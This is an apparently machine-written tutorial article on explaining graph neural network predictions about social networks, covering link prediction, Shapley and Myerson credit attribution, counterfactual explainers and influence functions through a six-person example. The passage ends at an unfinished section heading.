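# Explaining the predictions of models trained on social and relational data

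## What do models of social networks predict, and what does it mean to explain them?

A graph records relations as a set of nodes and a set of edges that each join two nodes. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are ties between them, such as friendship. Each node may also have attributes, for instance a person's age or home town. Coscia (2021), in *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist*, traces sociologists' use of such graphs to Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings, who mapped relations between people in "sociograms" in the early 1930s.

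Today the largest social graphs belong to platforms, which train models on them. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes a model that ranks friend suggestions at VK, a Russian social network whose graph has 194 million users and 28 billion edges. Snapchat, with hundreds of millions of daily users, also runs graph neural networks, according to *GiGL* (2025). A user who receives an odd suggestion may want to know where it came from, and so may the engineer who has to fix it. An explainer is a method that takes a trained model and one of its predictions and returns an answer to that question.

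### A network of six people

Ana, Ben and Cara all know one another. So do Dev, Eli and Fay. Cara also knows Dev, which makes seven edges in all.

```
Ana               Eli
 |  \            /  |
 |   Cara --- Dev   |
 |  /            \  |
Ben               Fay
```

Connected people tend to be alike, so if Ana's home town is missing from the record, Ben's and Cara's home towns are a fair guide to it. Sociologists call this tendency homophily. The classic review, *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), found it in marriage, friendship, work, advice and other kinds of tie. *Social Capital in the United Kingdom* (Harris, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) measured it in the Facebook friendships of 20.5 million adults. Among people in the lowest tenth by socioeconomic status, about 20% of friends come from that same tenth and only 5% from the highest; if status had no bearing on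 friendship, both figures would be near 10%. The status scores are rough, since a model estimates them from signals such as the price of a person's phone and the average income of their area, and they correlate at only 0.39 with the incomes that people reported in a survey. Gender homophily also exists nearly everywhere, though *Cross-Gender Social Ties around the World* (Bailey, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found less of it in people's strongest ties than in their peripheral ones.

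Homophily arises partly because people befriend those who resemble them, and partly because the people they meet, at school or in the neighbourhood, mostly resemble them already. High-status people have more ties to other high-status people than low-status people do. Harris and colleagues attribute 59% of this gap to whom people befriend among those they meet, and the rest to where they make friends and who else is there.

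### How a model combines neighbours

The usual model for such data is the graph neural network (GNN). It holds a list of numbers for each person, the person's representation, which starts out as their attributes. It then recomputes every representation in rounds, or layers. This is message passing, and one formula covers it:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = f\left(h_v^{(l)},\ \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

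Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of person $v$ after $l$ rounds, and $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. Each round computes a person's new representation from their own previous one and those of their neighbours. The function $f$ is the same for everyone and ignores the order of the neighbours, and training sets its weights.

A toy version shows how far information travels. Give Dev the value 1 (Dev runs marathons, say) and everyone else 0, and let $f$ be the plain average of a person's own value and their neighbours' values. After one round, Cara's value is 1/4, because she averages over herself, Ana, Ben and Dev. Ana's is still 0. After the second round, Ana's value is 1/12, because Dev's value has reached her through Cara, although Ana and Dev have no tie. The attributes of Eli and Fay would need a third round to reach Ana. In general, a network with $L$ layers can use only information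 from within $L$ steps of a person (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*).

A single VK user can have tens of millions of people within two steps, because some users have tens of thousands of friends. Utushkin and colleagues therefore sample at most 30 neighbours per person at each step, which limits the total to 930.

### Three tasks

Link prediction takes a graph and two people with no edge between them, and scores how likely it is that the edge exists but is missing from the record, or that it will form later. A GNN typically computes a representation of each person and compares the two. Older methods count shared friends. Among the six people, eight of the fifteen pairs have no edge, and four of those eight share a friend: Ana and Dev share Cara, as do Ben and Dev, while Cara shares Dev with both Eli and Fay. What a score means depends on the training data.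 VK's model is trained on 1.4 billion past suggestions, each labelled positive if the user added the person shown, so its score estimates whether someone will accept a suggestion. That is not quite the same as whether the two people would have become friends without it.

Community detection takes a whole network and assigns its members to groups with dense ties inside and sparse ties between them. There is usually no known correct assignment to learn from. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (Pozo Montaño and Taboh, 2026) also found no agreed framework, with methods differing on whether a person can belong to more than one group. One definition, in *Partition Space Maps for Community Detection* (2026), requires a group to have more connection within itself than to the outside. Ana, Ben and Cara meet this definition, with three edges inside their group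 and one leading out. All six people together also meet it, with seven edges inside and none leading out, so a method needs some further criterion to choose among the 203 ways of dividing six people into groups.

Cascade prediction concerns things that spread, such as posts, rumours or product recommendations. A cascade is the record of who passed an item to whom, and when. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out one form of the task, in which a model uses everything that happened in an initial observation window to predict how much the cascade will grow in a later one. Some models, such as the one in *AutoCas* (2025), also use the wider social graph. A model can also predict whether one person will join a cascade. In *From Content Sharing to Opinion Shaping* (2026), a person joins if at least one of those they receive posts from is in the cascade and reshares.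 If Ana receives posts only from Ben and Cara, who both have a post and reshare it independently with chances of 0.2 and 0.3, then her chance of receiving it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44. Influence models estimate the causal effect of one person's action on another's.

### Two measures of accuracy

To test a link predictor, researchers hide some real edges and check how high the model ranks them. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case, such as a hidden friendship, scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To compute average precision, researchers find the share of true cases among the entries ranked at or above each true case, then average those shares.

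Suppose a tester hides the edge between Ana and Ben, then ranks the nine unconnected pairs by number of shared friends. Ana and Ben share one friend, Cara, so they rank above four of the eight false pairs and tie with the other four. If ties count as half, as in *Incomplete Graph Learning* (2025), the AUC is 6/8, or 0.75. Average precision could range from 0.2 to 1, depending on where the hidden edge is placed among the five tied pairs.

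The difference matters because unconnected pairs vastly outnumber friends in any large network, so a model with a high AUC can still fill the top of its list with errors. Bi, Jiao and colleagues (2024) ran 25 algorithms on 340 networks in *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction* and found that different measures often ranked the algorithms differently. They advise reporting AUC together with a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. The result also depends on which edges the testers hide. In *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction*, Bi, Deng and colleagues (2026) found across 45 networks that edges between well-connected nodes are easier to recover, so an AUC is hard to interpret without knowing which edges were hidden.

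### The forms an explanation can take

Suppose a platform has suggested Dev to Ana, and she asks why. The answer could take any of six forms.

| Form | What it gives | What Ana might read |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | A score for each attribute, for how much it mattered | "Your age raised the score a good deal, your home town hardly at all." |
| Explanation subgraph | The few nodes and edges responsible for the prediction | "The score rests on the ties Ana–Cara, Ben–Cara and Cara–Dev." |
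| Path | A chain of ties between the two people | "You know Cara, and Cara knows Dev." |
| Counterfactual | A smallest change that would have altered the outcome | "If Cara and Dev were not friends, we would not have suggested Dev." |
| Training examples | Past cases that shaped the prediction | "Two other users with one friend in common accepted a suggestion like this last year." |
| Readable model | The model's own rule, simple enough to follow | "We count shared friends, and you and Dev have one." |

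Most research concerns explainers that work on a GNN that has already been trained. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes three well-known ones: GNNExplainer searches for a compact subgraph and a few features that carry as much information as possible about the model's output, GraphLIME fits a simpler, readable model to the area around one node, and CF-GNNExplainer looks for the fewest edge removals that change the prediction. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains that counterfactual methods may alter attributes as well as edges. In Ana's case, the counterfactual is awkward because it removes a friendship that is not hers to end.

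Explaining a prediction about a pair is different from explaining one about a person, because which contacts matter depends on both members of the pair. Cara matters to the pairing of Ana with Dev, but if the platform had suggested one of Ben's colleagues to Ana, Ben would matter more. *Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Zhu, Luo and Tang, 2023) makes this point against explainers designed for classifying single nodes. Paths between the two people work well as explanations for pairs. *PaGE-Link* (2023) looks for short paths and avoids those that run through nodes with very many ties, since a path through someone with ties to almost everyone is not very informative.

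Zhu and colleagues also object that a separate explainer can misinterpret the model. Their own GNN instead selects a few important neighbours for each pair and outputs them with its prediction. The model is only partly readable, because a user can see which neighbours went in but not how the network used them. Counting shared friends is fully readable but is a much cruder predictor.

### Explaining the model and explaining the social world

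Explaining why a model made a prediction is different from explaining why something happens among people, but it is easy to mistake one for the other. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) builds this distinction into its tests of explainers. It checks an explanation against the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, when the aim is to explain the model, and against the true label when the aim is to explain the phenomenon.

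Suppose Cara takes up running in March, and a model correctly predicts that Ana will do so in April. An explainer attributes the prediction to Cara's running. That may be exactly right about the model, but it does not show that Cara influenced Ana.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows why observational data generally can't separate influence between friends from similarity between them. Suppose Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example might have inspired him, which would be influence. Or they might have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and the thrill-seeking behind that love might have led both to jump. Or the bridge might have been collapsing under them both. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian on the bridge if the cause is influence, but would have no effect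 on Ian if the cause is a shared temperament. Yet both causes can produce the same records. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of his own temperament and, because they are friends, of Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour whether or not there is any influence. Separating the two causes requires measuring the traits that drive either the friendship or the behaviour, or making strong assumptions.

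Measuring enough traits is hard. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, whose recent injuries led them to become friends and also changed their weight. Social network data would probably not include the injuries, but a model trained on it could still predict Lee's weight well from Pat's.

Explanations of models are still useful. Someone who wants to contest a prediction or find a fault in the system needs to know what the model used, and for that purpose Cara's running is the right explanation.

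### Predictions and explanations that rest on other people

VK's experiments suggest how much a prediction about one person depends on data about others. Utushkin and colleagues trained versions of the model with different inputs and measured the AUC for each user. With only gender, age and number of friends, the model reached 0.5244, barely above guessing. With only an identity number for each user it reached 0.5997, and with both, 0.6278. The identity number doesn't describe the user, so anything the model learns through it comes from the ties and responses to suggestions of that user and the people around them. Even the version with profiles alone uses friends' profiles, through message passing. A single new friendship can also change the representations of many other users.

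The best-known evidence comes from *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017), which estimated how often an ideal algorithm could guess a Twitter user's next word. The study covered 927 users and the 15 accounts each mentioned most. The past posts of eight or nine contacts were as informative as the user's own. Extrapolating to more contacts gave a maximum accuracy of about 61% from the contacts' posts alone and 64% with the user's own posts added, so 95% of the achievable accuracy required no data from the user.

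That figure is an upper bound, and no working system had reached it. Posts by unrelated accounts gave a limit of 51%, because people share a language and talk about the same news, so real ties added about ten points. The broader finding has held up in later work, though. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews a study of nearly 6,000 Twitter users in which the predictability from friends' records approached that from a person's own record as more friends were included.

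Explanations have this dependence too. Most of the answers in Ana's table involve other people. They name Cara, disclose that Cara and Dev are friends (which Ana may not have known), or draw on the history of two strangers. Cara and Dev did not ask for an explanation, and nobody consulted them about giving Ana one. A platform could avoid exposing anyone else by citing only Ana's own age and home town, but with a model like VK's, that would leave out most of what the score depends on.

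## How is credit for a prediction divided among connected people?

A prediction about Ana can depend largely on data about other people, so an explanation has to divide the credit among them. The main explanation methods hold the trained model fixed and are used to study how its output depends on the input data about Ana and the people around her. How people in the training data shaped the model is a separate problem. The methods often disagree, even when only three people are involved, because they measure different kinds of dependence.

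### One flag and two friends

Suppose a lender's model flags a loan applicant if at least one of their friends has missed a payment. Ana's friends Ben and Cara have both missed one, so the model flags her.

Leave-one-out scores each of the two friends by removing that person and recording how far the output falls. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the friends in the set $S$ count, with 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. Then $v(\emptyset)=0$, while $v(\{Ben\})$, $v(\{Cara\})$ and $v(\{Ben, Cara\})$ all equal 1. Removing either friend alone lowers the output by $1-1=0$, so each scores 0, although removing both would remove the flag. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to leave-one-out in *GStarX*, noting that the contribution of two such people shows only when both are missing. Homophily makes the problem common, because friends who resemble one another supply much the same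 information.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the gains of cooperation, averages over every order in which people could join. If Ben joins first, the output rises from 0 to 1. If Cara is already there, he adds nothing. His average contribution is 1/2. For a set $N$ of $n$ people, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

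For Ben, $S$ is either empty or contains only Cara, and each case has weight 1/2, so $\phi_{Ben}=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$. Cara's position is the same as his, so she gets 1/2 too.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once. The scores add up to the difference between the output with everyone and the output with no one. People whom the model treats interchangeably get equal scores. Someone who never affects the output gets 0. If a model is the sum of two others, each person's score is the sum of their scores in those two models. Leave-one-out fails the first condition here because its scores add up to 0 rather than 1.

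However, different rules can produce the same Shapley values. Suppose the lender flags Ana only if both friends have missed a payment. Ben now adds 1 if he joins second and nothing if he joins first, so he scores 1/2 again. The two rules differ in the interaction between the friends, $v(\{Ben,Cara\})-v(\{Ben\})-v(\{Cara\})+v(\emptyset)$, which is −1 under the "at least one" rule and +1 under the "both" rule. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* that a negative interaction means two inputs are redundant and a positive one means they reinforce each other. The difference matters to Ana because either friend could clear her alone under the "both" rule, but not under the "at least one" rule.

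### Scores for attributes

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives a gradient for every attribute and tie, so this method needs the least computation. It assumes that the effect of a slight change indicates the effect of a large one. That is reasonable for a model that responds smoothly to, say, income. The assumption fails for Ana's flag, because a slight change to Ben's record leaves the output at 1, and both friends score 0 again. Ties are harder still, since two people either have one or they don't. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) point out in *GNNExplainer* that gradients on a matrix of ties can be very large, but only over very small intervals.

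GraphLIME also scores attributes, but without looking inside the model. Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, collect the attributes of everyone within a few steps of the target, along with the model's prediction for each of them. They then look for the attributes on which people with similar predictions are also similar:

$$\min_{\beta\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\Big\|\bar L-\sum_k \beta_k \bar K^{(k)}\Big\|_F^2+\rho\sum_k\beta_k$$

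The matrix $\bar L$ records how similar the predictions are for each pair of people, and $\bar K^{(k)}$ records how similar each pair is on attribute $k$. The method chooses weights $\beta_k$ so that the attribute matrices together reproduce the prediction matrix. The last term penalises the weights, which drives most of them to zero. The explanation is the list of attributes with the largest weights.

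The method needs one prediction per neighbour plus a convex optimisation, which has no false minima to get stuck in. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) attributes the method's stability to this convexity, but also notes that the method cannot explain nodes. Ana may learn that missed payments mattered, but not whose. If two features carry the same information, as home town and school might, the method tends to give one of them a weight of zero, whereas Shapley values would split the credit between them.

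GraphLIME also assumes that an association among neighbours reveals what drives the prediction. This assumption can fail for the lender's model. Suppose only Ben and Cara have missed payments. The model flags Ana because of both, Ben because of Cara, Cara because of Ben, and Dev because of Cara. Everyone within two steps of Ana therefore has the same prediction, so there is no association to find. The method is better suited to an auditor who wants to know which kinds of data matter in a large and varied part of the network.

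### A part of the input that is enough

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the input that gives the same prediction by itself. The search covers only the computation graph, meaning the people and ties within reach of the model's layers. Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$, with attributes $X_S$, that has the most mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S)$$

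Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a trained model $H(Y)$ is constant, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the model least uncertain. There are exponentially many subgraphs, too many to try, so the method instead gives every tie a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. To explain a predicted class $\hat y$, it minimises

$$-\log P_\Phi\big(\hat y\mid A_c\odot\sigma(M),\,X_c\big)\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{j,k}\sigma(M_{jk})\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_{j,k}h\big(\sigma(M_{jk})\big)$$

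$A_c$ is the matrix of ties in the computation graph and $X_c$ holds the attributes. The mask $M$ contains one adjustable number per pair of people, $\sigma$ maps each number to a weight between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The first term is small when the masked graph still yields $\hat y$. The second penalises large explanations. The third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1 by penalising its entropy $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which peaks at 1/2. Finally, the method discards the ties with low weights.

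A second mask does the same for attributes. The method replaces each hidden value with one drawn from the data rather than with zero, because zero can be informative. For example, an applicant with zero missed payments is a good risk.

Ying and colleagues' method explains a prediction with a small subgraph, usually connected, and a few attributes. In their illustration, a model predicts that someone will play basketball, and the explanation is a cluster of friends who enjoy ball games. The method needs a new optimisation for each prediction, and the user has to choose the size of the explanation. The theory behind the weights it assigns to connections assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, so the search may settle on a local minimum, though Ying and colleagues found that these minima often gave good explanations.

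Ana's tie to Ben is enough on its own for her to be flagged, and so is her tie to Cara. The size penalty favours an explanation that includes only one of them. GNNExplainer may therefore name either friend, and Ana would have no way of knowing that the other tie would also have been enough.

Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, set a stricter standard for "enough". They ask which people and attributes, held at their true values, preserve the prediction when everything else is random. Their example of why this matters is a model that outputs 1 if four people's values add up to at least 0. If an explainer replaces whatever it leaves out with zeros, then an empty explanation passes, because four zeros add up to 0. Random values expose the mistake. Zorro scores a selection $S$ by

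$$\mathcal F(S)=\Pr_Z\big[\Phi\big(X\odot M_S+Z\odot(1-M_S)\big)=\Phi(X)\big]$$

where $M_S$ is 1 for the selected values and 0 elsewhere, and $Z$ holds random values drawn from the same columns of the data. The algorithm starts with nothing, adds whichever person or attribute raises the score most, and repeats until the score passes a threshold such as 0.85 or 0.98. Suppose one user in ten has missed a payment. An empty explanation of Ana's flag then scores $1-0.9^2=0.19$. Ben's record alone scores 1, so Zorro stops there, though a variant goes on to look for further explanations.

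Zorro returns definite lists instead of weights, which makes its output easier to read. Its running time depends on the number of attributes and the number of people within reach, not on the size of the whole network. It leaves all ties in place, so it can show Ana whether a friend's data mattered but not whether the friendship did. It also draws each value separately, which produces improbable people, such as a 14-year-old with a mortgage, and removes the resemblance between friends that the model learned from.

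### The smallest change that alters the prediction

CF-GNNExplainer approaches the problem from the other side. To find the fewest deletions that change the prediction, Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, multiply the matrix of ties $A$ by a matrix $P$ of zeros and ones, in which each 0 deletes a tie, and minimise

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{pred}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{dist}$$

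The first term rewards moving away from the original prediction and becomes zero once the prediction has changed. The second counts the deleted ties. Since zeros and ones have no useful gradient, the method adjusts a matrix of continuous numbers and rounds it at each step, keeping the smallest successful set of deletions so far. The amount of computation grows with the number of steps (500 in the tests) times the square of the number of people within reach. The user doesn't have to choose how many ties to delete, but the search can fail, as it did for 7% to 39% of the nodes in three artificial test networks.

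The method would have to delete both of Ana's ties to clear her, but only one under the "both friends" rule. The approaches differ under the lender's two rules as follows.

| Method | "At least one friend" | "Both friends" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Interaction between the two | −1 | +1 |
| Smallest part that is enough | Ben alone, or Cara alone | Ben and Cara |
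| Fewest ties to delete | Both | Either one |

A sufficient explanation thus leaves out a redundant friend, and a counterfactual leaves out a friend whose help was also required. In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out that in larger graphs a sufficient explanation may also include unnecessary ties, since the entire graph is always sufficient, while a counterfactual may contain only part of the real reason. Their method, CF², looks for a few ties that produce the prediction by themselves and whose removal changes it. Under either of the lender's rules, only Ben and Cara together meet both conditions, so Ana learns which friends mattered but not which rule the lender used.

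Some counterfactuals also require adding a tie. Suppose Dev has missed a payment but Ben and Cara have not, and Ana wants to know what would have got her flagged. A tie to Dev would have, but no deletion could. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) traces the limitation of deletion to the multiplication of $P$ by $A$. Where two people have no tie, the entry in $A$ is 0, so the product stays at 0 whatever the value in $P$, and the gradient is also 0. The paper's successor to CF-GNNExplainer, XPlore, drops the multiplication. It starts from a matrix of adjustable numbers that records the existing ties, with a little noise, and lets any entry rise or fall, so it can add ties as easily as delete them. The user can also bias the starting values towards or away from particular ties, for instance to make the search less likely to delete other people's friendships.

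XPlore also changes attributes, by multiplying each one by an adjustable factor, and its distance term covers both kinds of change. The earlier difficulty remains, because a count of zero missed payments stays at zero whatever the factor. Searching for additions also requires an entry for every pair of people. VK's users form about 19 quadrillion pairs, so the search would have to stay within a small neighbourhood on a network that large. XPlore is one of several methods that allow additions. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* also describes ATEX-CF, which uses techniques for attacking models to find additions and deletions together.

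Some ties join more than two people, such as membership of a club or a group chat. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks*, Veglianti, Antonelli and Tolomei (2026) offer two kinds of deletion for these ties. The first removes one person from the group, and the second dissolves the group for everybody. If the lender's model used a club that Ana belongs to, the first kind would at least describe something she could do, which is to leave the club.

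Counterfactuals are the natural choice for a person who wants a different outcome, but Lucic and colleagues warn that the changes a counterfactual suggests are candidates and don't guarantee a way to get that outcome.

### Shapley values beyond two friends

With two friends there are only four sets to evaluate, but with 30 there are about a billion. SubgraphX, described in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), avoids evaluating most of them by searching and sampling. The search starts with everyone who can affect the prediction and removes people one at a time, keeping the remaining group connected. SubgraphX treats each candidate subgraph as a single player and estimates its Shapley value from a sample of 100 sets of nearby people. It returns the connected subgraph with the highest estimated value among those below a chosen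 size.

Scoring people as a group helps with redundancy. When Ben and Cara are treated as one player, they receive the full credit of 1 for Ana's flag, so a search that scores them jointly can favor keeping them together.

SubgraphX is slow. For molecules with about 25 atoms, it took 78 seconds per explanation, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer. Sampling from the whole molecule, which required 1,000 samples, took 865 seconds, and trying every set took more than ten hours. Yuan and colleagues argue that the better explanations justify the time.

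Muschalik and colleagues showed that exact values are sometimes practical to compute. Two people can interact in a GNN only if some person receives information from both of them, so most interactions are zero and need no calculation. For a molecule with 30 atoms, their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, needed 7,693 runs of the model instead of a billion. The method applies to predictions about a whole graph and assumes that the model's final stage is linear, for instance an average over all nodes followed by a weighted sum.

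Exact Shapley values are much harder to compute for social networks than for molecules, because the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of people within reach. An atom has a handful of neighbours, while VK's model can sample 930 people around a user. Those people form about $10^{280}$ sets, so Shapley values for a model like that will remain estimates.

### Blanking a friend's data or removing the friend

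All these calculations require the output "without Ben", and there is more than one way to produce it. Suppose the lender now predicts Ana's missed payments by averaging the number her friends have missed. Ben has missed two and Cara six, so the prediction is four.

Setting Ben's count to zero gives (0 + 6)/2 = 3, so Ben seems to raise the prediction by 1. Deleting the tie gives 6, because Cara's weight rises from 1/2 to 1, so Ben seems to lower the prediction by 2. If the explainer replaces Ben's count with the average for the network, say 1, the prediction is 3.5 and he raises it by 0.5. Both the size and the direction of Ben's effect depend on how the explainer removes him, although the model and the data are the same in all three cases.

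Dividing by the number of friends in this way is a form of normalisation, and most GNNs use some form of it. The widely used graph convolutional network weights a message between two people by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a person's number of friends plus one. In the six-person network, Cara's message to Ana has weight $1/\sqrt{4\times3}$, or 0.29. Deleting the tie between Ana and Ben raises that weight to $1/\sqrt{4\times2}$, or 0.35. Deleting one of a person's ties therefore also changes the weight of messages from their remaining friends.

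CF-GNNExplainer recomputes these weights after each deletion, which is right for estimating what the model would have predicted if Ana and Ben were not friends. SubgraphX sets the data of absent people to zero and keeps their ties, on the grounds that graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure. GraphSHAP-IQ also keeps the ties but replaces the data with the network's average. Both methods estimate what Ben's record contributed, given that he and Ana are friends. The average is often the better replacement, since a record of zero missed payments counts in an applicant's favor.

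### Groups with no tie between them

If an explainer blanks Cara's data, she still passes Dev's data on to Ana. Removing Cara altogether leaves Ana and Dev in disconnected fragments. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* that this may bias Shapley scores, because the model was not trained on graphs like these.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from text, where the nodes are words and the edges are grammatical links. A film review describes the film as good-natured and "not a bad way to spend an hour". When a Shapley calculation scores the word "good" in "good-natured", it includes the combination of "not" and "good", which sounds negative and lowers the score, even though "not" modifies "bad" in the review.

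Roger Myerson had proposed a remedy in 1977. His reasoning, as *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) summarises it, was that players without a connection should not be able to cooperate. A disconnected set is therefore worth the sum of its connected pieces:

$$v^G(S)=\sum_{C\in\mathcal C(S)}v(C)$$

where $\mathcal C(S)$ is the collection of connected pieces of $S$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value computed from $v^G$ instead of $v$.

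For example, a model might rate groups of people from just the chain Ana–Cara–Dev, giving 6 to any group that contains both Ana and Dev and 0 to all others. The Shapley values are 3 for Ana, 3 for Dev and 0 for Cara, who never changes the output. Myerson's rule treats Ana and Dev without Cara as two separate pieces worth 0 each. Only the full chain is worth 6, so each person gets 2, and Cara receives credit for connecting the other two.

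The Myerson value is the only way of dividing credit that meets two conditions. The members of each connected piece share exactly what that piece is worth, as *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) sets out, and deleting a tie changes the values of the two people it joined by the same amount. In the chain, deleting the tie between Cara and Dev lowers each of their values by 2.

The restriction also saves work, because the model has to run only on connected groups. In the six-person network, these are 30 of the 63 possible groups. The number of connected groups still grows exponentially, so larger networks need approximations. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a compact substitute for the model to a sample of its outputs and calculates the values from the substitute. For a molecule with 14 atoms, this took 0.76 seconds, compared with 169 seconds for the exact Myerson values, and the two sets of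 scores were nearly proportional. The comparison covered only three molecules, none with more than 14 atoms.

Bui and colleagues extend the Myerson value to pairs, and their explainer, MAGE, uses the results to find several connected groups at once, including groups that lower the prediction. Zhang and colleagues use the Hamiache-Navarro value, which takes into account distance as well as connection. In a chain of three people, it gives no weight to what the first person adds to the person at the other end alone, and it reduces the weight of what the first person adds to the other two together from 1/3 to 1/4.

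Whether Cara deserves her 2 points depends on the model. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) states the assumption behind Myerson's rule, that the effects of disconnected groups add up. If they do, then $v^G$ equals $v$, the Myerson and Shapley values coincide, and the rule only makes the calculation faster. If they don't, the Myerson value describes a model that never combines unconnected people, and the real model may well combine them. Muschalik and colleagues found that a GNN with a non-linear final stage produced interactions between atoms too far apart to exchange messages. For such a model, Myerson's rule is defensible if the model's outputs on disconnected fragments are just artefacts of unfamiliar input. But if the model combines Ana's data with Dev's at the final stage, the rule credits Cara for a connection that the model didn't use.

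## How do explanations account for the people the model was trained on?

Other people's data affect Ana's prediction at two points. Her friends' data enter the calculation when the model scores her, and the methods described so far divide the credit for that contribution. Earlier, during training, other people's data determined the model's weights, and those people may have no connection to Ana.

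### Dev's label

Suppose a ticket seller's model scores how likely someone is to buy a ticket for a band's next concert. It multiplies a weight $w$ by the share of the person's friends who follow the band. Among the six people, only Cara follows it. The model learns $w$ from two labels: Ben bought a ticket last time (1) and Dev did not (0). Half of Ben's friends follow the band and a third of Dev's do, so least squares chooses the $w$ that minimises

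$$\left(\tfrac{w}{2}-1\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{w}{3}-0\right)^2$$

The minimum is at $w=18/13$, or about 1.385. Half of Ana's friends follow the band, so she scores 0.69.

Without Dev's label, only the first term remains, so $w$ is 2 and Ana scores 1.0. His label therefore lowered her score by almost a third. Yet Dev is not Ana's friend, and an explainer that holds the model fixed attributes none of her score to his label, because the label is not an input when the model scores her.

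A fixed-model explanation describes what this model would output for a different input, while a retrained-model explanation describes what it would output if it had been trained on different data. Ana's score shows how much the two can differ.

| Change | Ana's score, model fixed | Ana's score, model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Delete Dev's label | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Delete the tie Cara–Dev | 0.69 | 1.00 |
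| Delete the tie Ana–Ben | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| Delete Ben | 1.38 | 0 |

Deleting the tie between Cara and Dev has the same effect as deleting Dev's label, because none of his remaining friends follows the band, so his label no longer constrains $w$. Deleting Ben has opposite effects in the two columns. If the model stays fixed, Ana's score doubles because Cara becomes her only friend. But a retrained model learns $w=0$, because Ben was the only buyer in the training data.

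If Ana wants to know which facts about her and her friends produced today's score, she needs the fixed-model column. If Dev withdraws his data and the seller retrains the model, the retrained column shows what happens to her score. Readers can't always tell which kind of explanation a paper means. For instance, *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a node's "influence" by deleting the node and rerunning the already trained model, whereas most work on "influence functions" estimates the effect of retraining.

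### Estimating the effect of retraining

The direct way to measure a label's effect is to train the model again without it. That takes one training run per label, and VK's model has 1.4 billion labels. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i})-f(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

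Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the weights trained without label $i$, $f$ for the output to explain and $N$ for the number of labels. The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ measures how the loss on label $i$ changes as the weights change. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, and a large value for a weight means that this loss rises steeply when the weight moves away from its trained value. The gradient $\nabla f$ converts the change in the weights into a change in the output.

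For Dev's label, with half the squared error as the loss, $\nabla\ell_i$ is 0.154, $H$ is 0.181 and $\nabla f$ is 0.5. The estimated change in Ana's score is $\tfrac12\times0.5\times0.154/0.181$, or 0.21, and the true change is 0.31. The two differ because the formula extrapolates from a very slight reduction in the label's weight, and Dev's label is half of the training data. The gap is usually much smaller when each label is a small part of the data.

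### Removing a tie or a person

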